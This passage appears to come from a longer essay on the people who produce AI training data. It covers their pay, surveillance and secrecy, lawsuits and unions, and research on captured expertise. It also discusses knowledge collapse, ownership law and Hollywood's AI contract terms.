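In 2019 Cade Metz of the *New York Times* visited an office in Bhubaneswar, India, where iMerit employees outlined polyps in videos of patients' colons. They were not doctors, and they earned between $150 and $200 a month. In Venezuela, many people turned to labelling platforms as the economy collapsed, partly because the platforms paid in dollars. In 2023 the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who worked on Scale AI's platform Remotasks. All but two said that the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work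 they had finished.

In the best-known case, OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of murder, rape and child abuse so that a model could learn to filter them out of ChatGPT. Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a report in *Time* that some of the workers took home as little as $1.32 an hour. According to *Time*, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings, managers and quality checks.

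Developers needed a different kind of worker once they began training models on rubrics and long professional tasks. Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, first used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) put Mercor's value at $10 billion in February and described this training work as one clear case of AI creating a new kind of job. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), reported in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors valued the company at $20 billion by November.

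In 2026 about 30,000 contractors worked through Mercor each week, and the company paid out over $4 million a day. If it paid that much seven days a week, the average contractor received about $930 a week. These totals do not show how many hours people worked or how much pay varied between contractors.

The highest rates come from job advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) cites a Mercor listing for financial advisers at $90 to $150, a figure the publication said it had not verified.

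| Date | Work | Pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mechanical Turk tasks | about $2 an hour | Median from task records |
| 2019 | Labelling medical videos, India | $150–200 a month | Press report |
| 2023 | Labelling violent text, Kenya | from $1.32 an hour | Press report of take-home pay |
| 2025 | Rating and training models, US | $15 an hour | Median from a survey, paid hours only |
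| 2025 | Tasks on Scale AI's platform Outlier | about $4–5 an hour | Two workers' estimates, unpaid time included |
| July 2026 | Financial advice | $90–150 an hour | Advertisement |
| October 2026 | Civil rights law | up to $400 an hour | Advertisement |

An advertised rate applies only to paid hours, and the advertiser does not promise how many there will be. The two Outlier estimates come from AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, in which workers in Portugal and the United States counted their unpaid meetings, training and administration. Those workers may be unusual, but any freelancer would need to make the same adjustment. For example, a lawyer who bills two hours at $400 an hour and spends another six unpaid hours on interviews, tests and waiting has earned $100 an hour.

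### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in September 2025, is the fullest recent account of data workers' pay and conditions in the US. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The workers named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Many of the workers rated search results or chatbots' answers.

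The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 per hour at the desk. More than half of respondents were not paid for taking the tests that qualify people for a project.

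The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The report is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are, and it contains little evidence about the highest-paid specialists.

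### How control affects the data

About 69% of the respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described being paid for only five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limit. Difficult cases are the most likely to be skipped, and they are where an expert's judgement adds most. Unless somebody with more time completes them, the finished data will contain too few of them.

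Payment rules can also distort the choice of examples. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it did not. This encourages workers to reuse weaknesses they already know, much as the hatchery's fines encouraged chick sexers to put doubtful birds in with the males.

Reviewers sometimes know less than the people whose work they review. A former Outlier worker who specialised in business had to appeal after a non-specialist marked down the worker's answer. Managers advised the worker to produce more work to raise their average score instead. Until late 2024, Google's instructions encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they were not qualified to judge. New instructions then told them to rate the parts they understood.

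In a medical example from the survey, an evaluator reported that a model had recommended ginkgo to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements, and called the claim "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline that a ginkgo extract probably helps. The model may have overstated the benefit, but a rating based on the evaluator's view would train it to reject advice that has some support.

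Some labels may contain no human judgement. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to ask Google's model Gemini when they did not know something, instead of spending an hour on research. Mercor forbids its contractors to use AI because clients are paying for human expertise. One retail specialist there, whose target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, asked chatbots for help anyway.

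She first turned off Insightful, the monitoring software on her computer. Mercor uses it to record hours and can deduct time that it classes as unproductive. Other contractors have turned it off to read instructions or finish a task unpaid, because they feared losing the job if they took longer than the target time. If managers then use the recorded times to set the next target, they will set it too low.

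In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five legal complaints over Scale AI's monitoring of workers, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that up to 19 trackers follow workers on Outlier and log their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned back into a video of the whole session. Developers collect much the same kind of work traces to train agents. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations and said that contributors agree to practices it discloses. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

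Contractors often do not know whose model they are training. Managers refer to "the client", projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers to reveal the details. This secrecy can lower the quality of the data, because the right label may depend on how the data will be used. The hospital radiologists changed their label for an enlarged heart once they had decided what the software was for, and an annotator who does not know the purpose cannot adapt labels to it. Secrecy also weakens workers' bargaining position, since they cannot prove to another employer what they have done.

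Projects stop suddenly for reasons that have little to do with the workers. For example, an AI company finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a firm such as Mercor to hire chemists. Once the chemists have produced enough data for a trial, work stops while the company tests it. The company may then ask for slightly different data that takes longer to produce. This costs more than the supplier estimated, so the supplier cuts pay or sets tighter targets. The company may also decide that it needs only organic chemists, or that it needs no more data.

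In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. The new project had no help channels, and workers could no longer message one another. They had lost two kinds of help that labellers on other projects had. The retina specialists who graded eye photographs became more consistent by discussing difficult cases, and InstructGPT's labellers could ask the researchers questions in a chat room.

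Most of this evidence is testimony, and it does not measure how much time pressure reduces accuracy. A company could measure this by giving the same tasks to similar workers under different time limits and having specialists check the results. It is reasonable to think that tight limits harm difficult judgements more than simple ones, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whose judgement does a label record?

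Even an annotator with plenty of time may have to record someone else's view. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two image annotation companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that annotators worked to categories that managers passed down from clients. Earlier research had mostly attributed biased labels to annotators' personal biases. Most people involved treated the categories as a technical matter and did not question them.

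Miceli and Julian Posada reached a similar conclusion in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Workers who depended on the income followed instructions they might otherwise have challenged, and the software often gave them no way to express a different interpretation.

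ICCR's *Exploitation of Data Workers* cites the example of Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled selfies by race, gender and age for facial recognition systems. An annotator may think nobody can tell a stranger's race from a photograph, but the form requires an answer, and the label then looks like the annotator's own judgement.

Clients need some common categories to combine the work of hundreds of people. Miceli's findings are therefore a reason to let annotators challenge categories, not to abandon categories altogether. Clients seldom seem to want such challenges. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes the indirect signs clients use to sort good data from bad, and argues that clients usually mention workers only to blame them for faults.

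Miceli also helped develop the Data Workers' Inquiry. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* describes it as a research project in which data workers write the questions themselves. They can then raise problems that an outside researcher or a client would not think to ask about.

### Why people accept the work

Many people supply training data because they need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some had lost work to the technology they now train. A graphic designer in her fifties joined Mercor after 85% of her work disappeared in a year.

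Flexibility also matters, particularly to people who cannot easily work elsewhere. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and others were looking after children. One worker had switched to online work after catching COVID three times at a campus job. Many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

Some people enjoy the work. One copywriter enjoyed writing tasks and rubrics for Mercor, and said that the first project felt like having a real job. A GlobalLogic rater liked checking a model's facts and tone and became good at it, but her employer then moved her to unrelated tasks that changed every day. The move was also a loss for the client, which had paid for a year of practice and then stopped using it.

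In the survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed it would replace the respondents themselves. Accepting the work can still make sense for each of them, because if the model will learn the job from somebody else anyway, a person who refuses loses the pay and is no less likely to be replaced.

### Lawsuits and unions

Most firms of this kind hire their specialists as independent contractors, who in the US have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment benefit. Lawyers for the workers argue that their clients are really employees because the firms control them so closely.

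Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in California on those grounds. He alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. A settlement compensates the workers without deciding whether they were employees.

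Mercor faces several similar suits. One was filed in Texas on 8 May 2026 on behalf of more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). An arbitrator decides in private, usually for one worker at a time, so if the judge agrees, there will probably be no ruling that covers everyone.

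Workers have also organised. In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had labelled data or moderated content for companies including Meta and OpenAI voted to form a union. A year later, 97 Kenyan workers wrote to President Biden and compared their conditions to modern slavery. Kenyan labellers have since set up the Data Labelers Association. Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, campaigns for better treatment and helps members share information about problems.

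The clearest gains have come in the United States. With support from the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rate Google's search results won their first pay rise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, people who write help pages for Google through the contractor Accenture negotiated a contract that guarantees remote work and 30 days' notice of layoffs. It also bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. The contract is binding, unlike the petition in which Meta's employees sought a similar limit.

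### Do people with tacit knowledge have leverage?

Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* columnist, thinks many workers are in a stronger position than they realise. In a July 2026 column, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), she argues that the knowledge that would make AI useful in many workplaces exists only in employees' heads. Her main examples are Bridgewater's investors and Ford's veteran engineers. She says companies need employees' consent and active help to capture this knowledge, and cannot extract it with stopwatches, as Taylor tried to. Experienced people in jobs that are hard to codify should therefore have considerable leverage over the next few years. She adds that companies will struggle if staff distrust them or expect no share of the gains.

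The Bridgewater case supports O'Connor's argument less than she suggests. She writes that better prompts did not work there, but most of the improvement came from instructions the investors wrote. Her main point still holds, because the investors had to cooperate by writing them.

She also overstates the need for consent. Meta's recordings and Colleague Skill show that employers can get a record without their workers' goodwill, though the record is probably poorer.

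O'Connor's column is about employees who train their own company's systems. Freelancers have a harder time, because a refusal matters only if the buyer cannot go to somebody else. Suppose that *n* people have the same knowledge and each would refuse to sell it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

probability that nobody sells = *q*^*n*

If each expert is 90% likely to refuse, a company that depends on one has a 90% chance of getting nothing. With five experts the chance falls to 59%, and with 50 to about 0.5%.

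Foody distinguishes between knowing how a task gets done and knowing how a particular company does it. Many lawyers know how to limit a client's liability, so Mercor needs to persuade only a few of them. But perhaps only two engineers at a carmaker know why a certain part keeps failing. O'Connor's argument is convincing in the engineers' case but much less so in the lawyers', unless their speciality is very rare.

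Mercor has plenty of people to choose from. Foody claims its network includes more than five million experts, and 30,000 active contractors would be 0.6% of them. When Mercor cut the rate for tagging videos from $21 to $16, thousands still joined the new project, including people in states where $16 was below the minimum wage. Tagging videos needed little expertise, but contractors on skilled projects have also reported falling pay and rising demands.

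Experts also sell their knowledge only once, but the buyer can keep using it. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics wrote rubrics steadily for a year, on projects limited to questions the model got wrong. Late in 2025 he noticed that the model could find the right papers on every obscure theory or language he tried. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one, the project ended, and five months later he was still looking for work. He had no continuing claim on what he had already supplied. Knowledge that keeps changing should hold its value longer, because clients have to come back for corrections.

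The advertised $400 an hour suggests that some specialists are scarce, at least until an AI company has what it needs from them. Everyone else's leverage depends more on acting together. The calculation above assumes that people decide separately, but if 50 experts bargain as a group, they are almost as hard to avoid as a single expert. The economist Daron Acemoglu has proposed organisations similar to unions that would own data collectively, so that companies could not play one seller off against another. Google's raters won their 2023 pay rise by organising, even though they were far easier to replace than a veteran engineer at Ford.

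## Who owns captured know-how, and who gains from it

Freelance specialists are at least paid for the data they supply. Employees often supply theirs as a by-product of the job, and their employer can use it to help other workers or to replace them. The best-measured case is a large American software company that in 2020 began giving its customer support agents an AI assistant trained on the company's past conversations.

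In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents through about 3 million chats. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The average chat lasted 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

The assistant was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on conversations with labels such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Its developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, and they know when to reassure an annoyed customer, a skill that is hard to put into a rule. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they used 38% of them.

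### What the assistant changed

The company could train only a few people at a time, so agents on the same team got the assistant in different months. The researchers used these delays to estimate its effect:

chats resolved per hour = agent's usual level + month effect + experience effect + β × assistant + error

"Assistant" is 1 in months when the agent had the assistant and 0 otherwise. The first three terms account for differences in skill between agents, busy periods such as tax season, and improvement with time in the job. β is the gain from the assistant, which was an extra 0.30 chats an hour, a 15% increase on the earlier average of 1.97. A pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the assistant, gave a similar result.

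Nearly all the benefit went to less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more chats an hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in that rate, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower customer ratings. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

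The weaker agents also came to write more like the best ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how close the two groups' messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant and stayed level among those without it. A top agent's own messages from before and after the assistant's introduction scored only 0.67 against each other, so the rise is larger than it sounds. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because what customers ask about also affects what agents write.

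Agents who had used the assistant for several months kept some of their improvement when the software failed. They still finished chats faster than they had before getting the assistant, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that the agents learned something from the assistant.

It is less clear that novices learned from the top performers. Nobody compared this assistant with one trained on average agents' chats, or with ordinary GPT-3 given the same links to documents. The assistant also made agents' English more fluent, particularly in the Philippines, and GPT-3 could probably have done that without the company's data. The study is therefore strong evidence that the assistant helped novices, but weaker evidence that it did so by passing on captured expertise.

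The company gained the most obvious benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that it could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. Newer agents with the assistant were less likely to quit. Managers thought some agents may have earned bigger bonuses, which make up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, but warned that companies usually raise targets when too many people meet them.

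Top performers supplied many of the examples, but their own results improved little. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they cannot tell whether anyone received extra pay for those examples. The bonuses they describe rewarded measures such as speed and problems solved rather than useful training data. The researchers suggest that companies may need to start paying workers for that data.

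A company would have its own reason to do so. The top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though their work got slightly worse. If they stop working out their own answers, the next version of the assistant will have less to learn from. The researchers found no sign of this during the study. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also reports signs that AI assistance can disrupt top performers' work, so the problem may not be limited to one firm.

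### Where the next experts come from

Braverman expected employers to use captured skill to replace craftsmen with cheaper workers. Automation could also do slower damage by changing how people become skilled. Ide (2025) models mathematically how this might happen in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*.

People in the economic model work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice learns tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and becomes exactly as good as that expert, so every novice wants to work for the best experts. But novices have no savings, and they cannot borrow to pay for a place because lenders cannot repossess a skill. They can offer only cheap labour, which becomes less useful when a machine can do junior work.

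Suppose a leading tax lawyer employs ten juniors, then automates document checking and needs only five. The other five find jobs with an average lawyer, so nobody is out of work. A generation later, there are five lawyers rather than ten who are as good as the leader. If each also trains five juniors instead of ten, the next generation has 25 instead of 100. Output rises when the firm adopts the software, but good practice then spreads more slowly.

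Automation can also have the opposite effect. If the software saves the leading lawyer enough time to run three cases instead of one, with five juniors on each, she will employ 15 juniors and her methods will spread faster. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

The data so far cover only part of this chain. Ide cites several studies in which employment has fared relatively badly for junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI. He thinks this fits the loss of junior places better than it fits the growth of experts' practices. But the studies do not show where the affected juniors went, and the evidence that some graduates are joining smaller firms that once struggled to attract them is only anecdotal. Research on earlier disruptions shows that a person's first employer can affect skills and earnings for years.

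The customer support study complicates Ide's model, in which novices learn only from people, because novices in the study seem to have learned partly from the software assistant. However, the assistant's training data came from agents who had learned the job without it, so the study cannot show what happens when a whole generation learns from the assistant.

### Whether people will stop producing new knowledge

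In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) write about knowledge that a whole community shares. They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how share markets work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how much risk an investor can bear. People who study a problem usually gain both kinds, and some of the general knowledge reaches others.

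Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language account of the model, gives the example of a programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum. The programmer benefits mainly from the fix, and everyone else benefits because it was posted. If an AI agent supplies the fix, the programmer has less reason to investigate the bug and may never post a solution.

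If a community knows 100 useful solutions and a fifth of them go out of date every year, its members have to find 20 new ones a year to keep the total at 100. If AI advice cuts their discoveries to 10 a year, the total will shrink until it levels off at 50, where losses are also 10 a year. But in the model, people learn less from their own efforts when they have less general knowledge to build on, so they investigate less as the total shrinks, and it can keep falling to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. Personal advice from AI is then useless too, because nobody has the background to apply it.

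This happens in the model only if AI advice is accurate enough and people sharply cut their own effort in response. Moderately accurate AI can leave everyone better off, and better ways of sharing what people discover always help. In professions with compulsory training, AI reduces shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

As evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell as people turned to AI. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. People now share less on these sites, but that does not show that they know less.

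*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people cut their effort, although the result depends on it. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption looks doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's part in designing new proteins. They do consider a version of their model in which AI generates new data. In that version, shared knowledge can still shrink a great deal but never reaches zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that the generations in the model never overlap, so older people cannot teach younger ones.

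The model's most drastic implication is a temporary ban on AI agents, to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. In medicine, such a limit would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers the remedy politically infeasible and prefers better pooling of knowledge that people have checked, which the original model also supports and which doesn't require making AI less accurate.

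### Who owns the work and the recordings?

Under US copyright law, whatever employees create as part of their jobs is "work made for hire" and belongs to the employer from the start. Freelancers usually own what they write until a contract transfers it. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, in which the American actors' union answered members' questions about its 2023 contract, says of films, "The employer legally owns all materials created from your work". Any right to refuse a particular use is an exception that the union has to bargain for.

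American courts have not settled when an AI company needs a copyright owner's permission to train a model on a work. But even a clear victory for copyright owners would do little for most employees, because their employers own the copyright in what they produce at work.

Copyright protects the wording of a support agent's messages but not the method behind them. If software extracts a way of diagnosing faults from thousands of chats, neither the employer nor the agent owns that method through copyright. Clicks and keystrokes probably contain too little creative expression for copyright to cover them. In practice, whoever holds the files controls how this material is used.

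### What skill can an employee take away?

The law is more favourable to employees who want to use their own skill in a new job. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employers also cannot rely on the directive to limit employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment".

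It can be hard to tell which knowledge workers may use after they leave an employer. In an English case from 1986, a sales manager had left the poultry company Faccenda Chicken and started a rival business that sold fresh chicken from vans. He knew his old employer's customers, delivery routes and prices. The Court of Appeal decided that he had to keep this information confidential while he worked there, but could use it after he left, because it was not a trade secret.

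These rules protect the expert's freedom to leave with a skill but do not require the employer to give up its copy. Before machine learning, that hardly mattered, because a skill nobody had written down left with the person who had it.

Skill files may also shift the boundary between ordinary skill and trade secrets. An engineer's rule of thumb about when to reject a payment request is ordinary skill as long as it stays in the engineer's head. If the employer puts it in a file, restricts access to the file and gains an advantage over rivals who lack it, the file could qualify as a trade secret. The engineer could probably keep using the rule from memory but could not take the file to a new job.

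### Do employers in the EU need consent?

European law makes it hard for employers to rely on workers' consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely. European data protection authorities think employees can rarely give consent freely, since they may fear what will happen if they refuse.

An employer that wants to record its staff therefore usually needs another legal basis. The most likely one is a "legitimate interest", which requires the employer to show that the recording is necessary and that employees' interests do not outweigh its own. The employer must tell employees what the data is for and collect no more than it needs, and employees can object. The employer cannot assume that it may also train a model on chats it stored to handle complaints. If the recording poses a high risk to people's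 rights, the employer must assess that risk before recording starts.

Some countries also give employees collective rights. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule would almost certainly cover a recorder like Meta's. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. In France, the employer must consult the equivalent body but can go ahead without its approval.

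All these rules concern privacy and monitoring. They can prevent or limit recording, but they give employees no direct share in a model's value. They are also harder to apply after training, because a model's parameters may not identify anyone. European regulators judge case by case whether a model still contains personal data.

### Chinese scholars on skill files

The same gap exists in China, where Colleague Skill made it a public issue. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that a person's tacit knowledge does not fit well as either personal data, which China's Personal Information Protection Law and the GDPR govern, or an authored work, which intellectual property law covers.

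Qian and Yu, of Zhejiang University and Central South University, describe a skill file that someone published shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known adviser on university admissions. The file was built from his books and interviews and could answer questions in his voice. Qian and Yu also cite reports that Chinese companies have used former employees' chats and documents to build digital workers that continue their tasks.

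They argue that workers who exchange labour for pay do not also hand over the judgement they have developed through practice. They concede that it is often difficult to separate what a company taught someone from what that person developed alone. This is a serious problem for any claim of ownership, because a company that spent two years training an engineer could reasonably say that it had already paid for part of the engineer's judgement.

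Qian and Yu make a stronger point about responsibility. If a file imitates a former purchasing manager and approves a bad contract, colleagues may attribute the decision to the manager, who can neither correct the file nor switch it off. Qian and Yu want companies to tell people when their knowledge is being turned into a file and to give them a real chance to refuse. They also want a way to trace who built, deployed and used the file, and they suggest exploring ways for people to share in the profits.

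Chinese law lets employers process staff data without individual consent where personnel management requires it, under properly adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. It would be hard to argue that personnel management requires creating a stand-in for someone who has left. But the law might not cover a file that contains only working methods and no personal information.

### What writers and actors have won

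Unions can bargain for rights that the law does not provide, and Hollywood's unions have gone further than most. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents screenwriters, ended its 2023 strike with a contract that left open whether studios may train AI on scripts. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* explains that each side reserved its rights, and that the WGA can still argue that studios may not use scripts to develop AI.

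The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, adds a duty to tell the guild about certain deals. According to the contract text from WGA (2026), a studio must give written notice if it licenses scripts for training and all of the following are true:

- The licence goes to an outside company with no ties to the studio.
- The studio receives payment for it.
- The company will use the scripts to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public and creates new material.

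The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause does not require the studio to pay writers or get their permission, and it does not apply to a studio that trains its own model. The A.V. Club judged in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* that licensing would become only slightly more onerous for studios, which seems fair. Writers approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, but health insurance was a key focus of the negotiations, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of this clause.

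Actors accepted almost the same training clause in their 2026 contract. They have much stronger rights over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. The table combines the union's account of the 2023 terms with the changes described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| What the producer does | Performer's consent | Payment to the performer |
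|---|---|---|
| Uses a replica made during the performer's employment | Required for each new use, with few exceptions | In most cases |
| Uses a replica made independently of the film | Required, with few exceptions | At least the minimum day rate, plus repeat fees where an actor would earn them |
| Licenses performances to train an outside company's AI | Not required | Open to discussion |

The 2026 terms also bar producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the performer could have refused the work. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for these protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing.

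The difference between the first two rows and the third also applies outside Hollywood. A replica copies one identifiable person, so it is clear whom to ask and pay. Much the same is true of a skill file built from one engineer's messages. Training on thousands of performances or support chats mixes everyone's work together, and the actors got little more than notice for that use. Unions in other industries would probably find it easier to win control over skill files than over pooled training data.

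### Consent, royalties, vetoes and collective licences

Requiring consent is the simplest remedy, but it would change little for many workers. When members asked the actors' union whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a scan, the union replied that "the short answer is yes". Its contract requires that actors hear about the scan in advance and sign for it separately, so they can at least turn down the job knowing what it involves. A well-known actor can refuse a job more easily than a new support agent can.

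Royalties would pay people each time someone used their knowledge, as residuals pay writers and actors when a broadcaster repeats a programme. The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell whose examples contributed to a particular answer from a model. A company could instead share out a fixed sum. If 5,000 agents divided a million dollars equally, each would get $200, regardless of skill. Paying by the number of chats would reward people for producing more chats, even if those chats taught the model nothing. A royalty is much more practical for a skill file, because the company knows whose work it contains and can count how often the file is opened.

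One worker's veto would hardly affect a model that learns from 5,000 people, but a collective veto could stop the project. The objection to a collective veto is that top performers could have used it to block a tool that helped their colleagues, since the support agents who gained most from the assistant were the newest and weakest. The actors' union said it did not seek a ban on AI because US labour law limits what unions can bargain over, and because a ban would not bind companies that have no contract with the union. German works councils have a weaker veto, which a conciliation board can overrule.

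Under a collective licence, one organisation would sell the right to use many people's work and divide the money among them. Music societies already do this for songs on the radio. A collective licence suits pooled data because the buyer makes one deal and no one has to trace each answer to its source. But unlike a radio station that wants a particular hit, an AI company that wants examples of good customer service can buy them elsewhere. Freelancers also face a legal obstacle, because US competition law can treat independent contractors who agree on a price as a cartel, even when each has far less power than the buyer. In 2022 the European Commission removed much of that risk in the EU with guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain together over pay and conditions.
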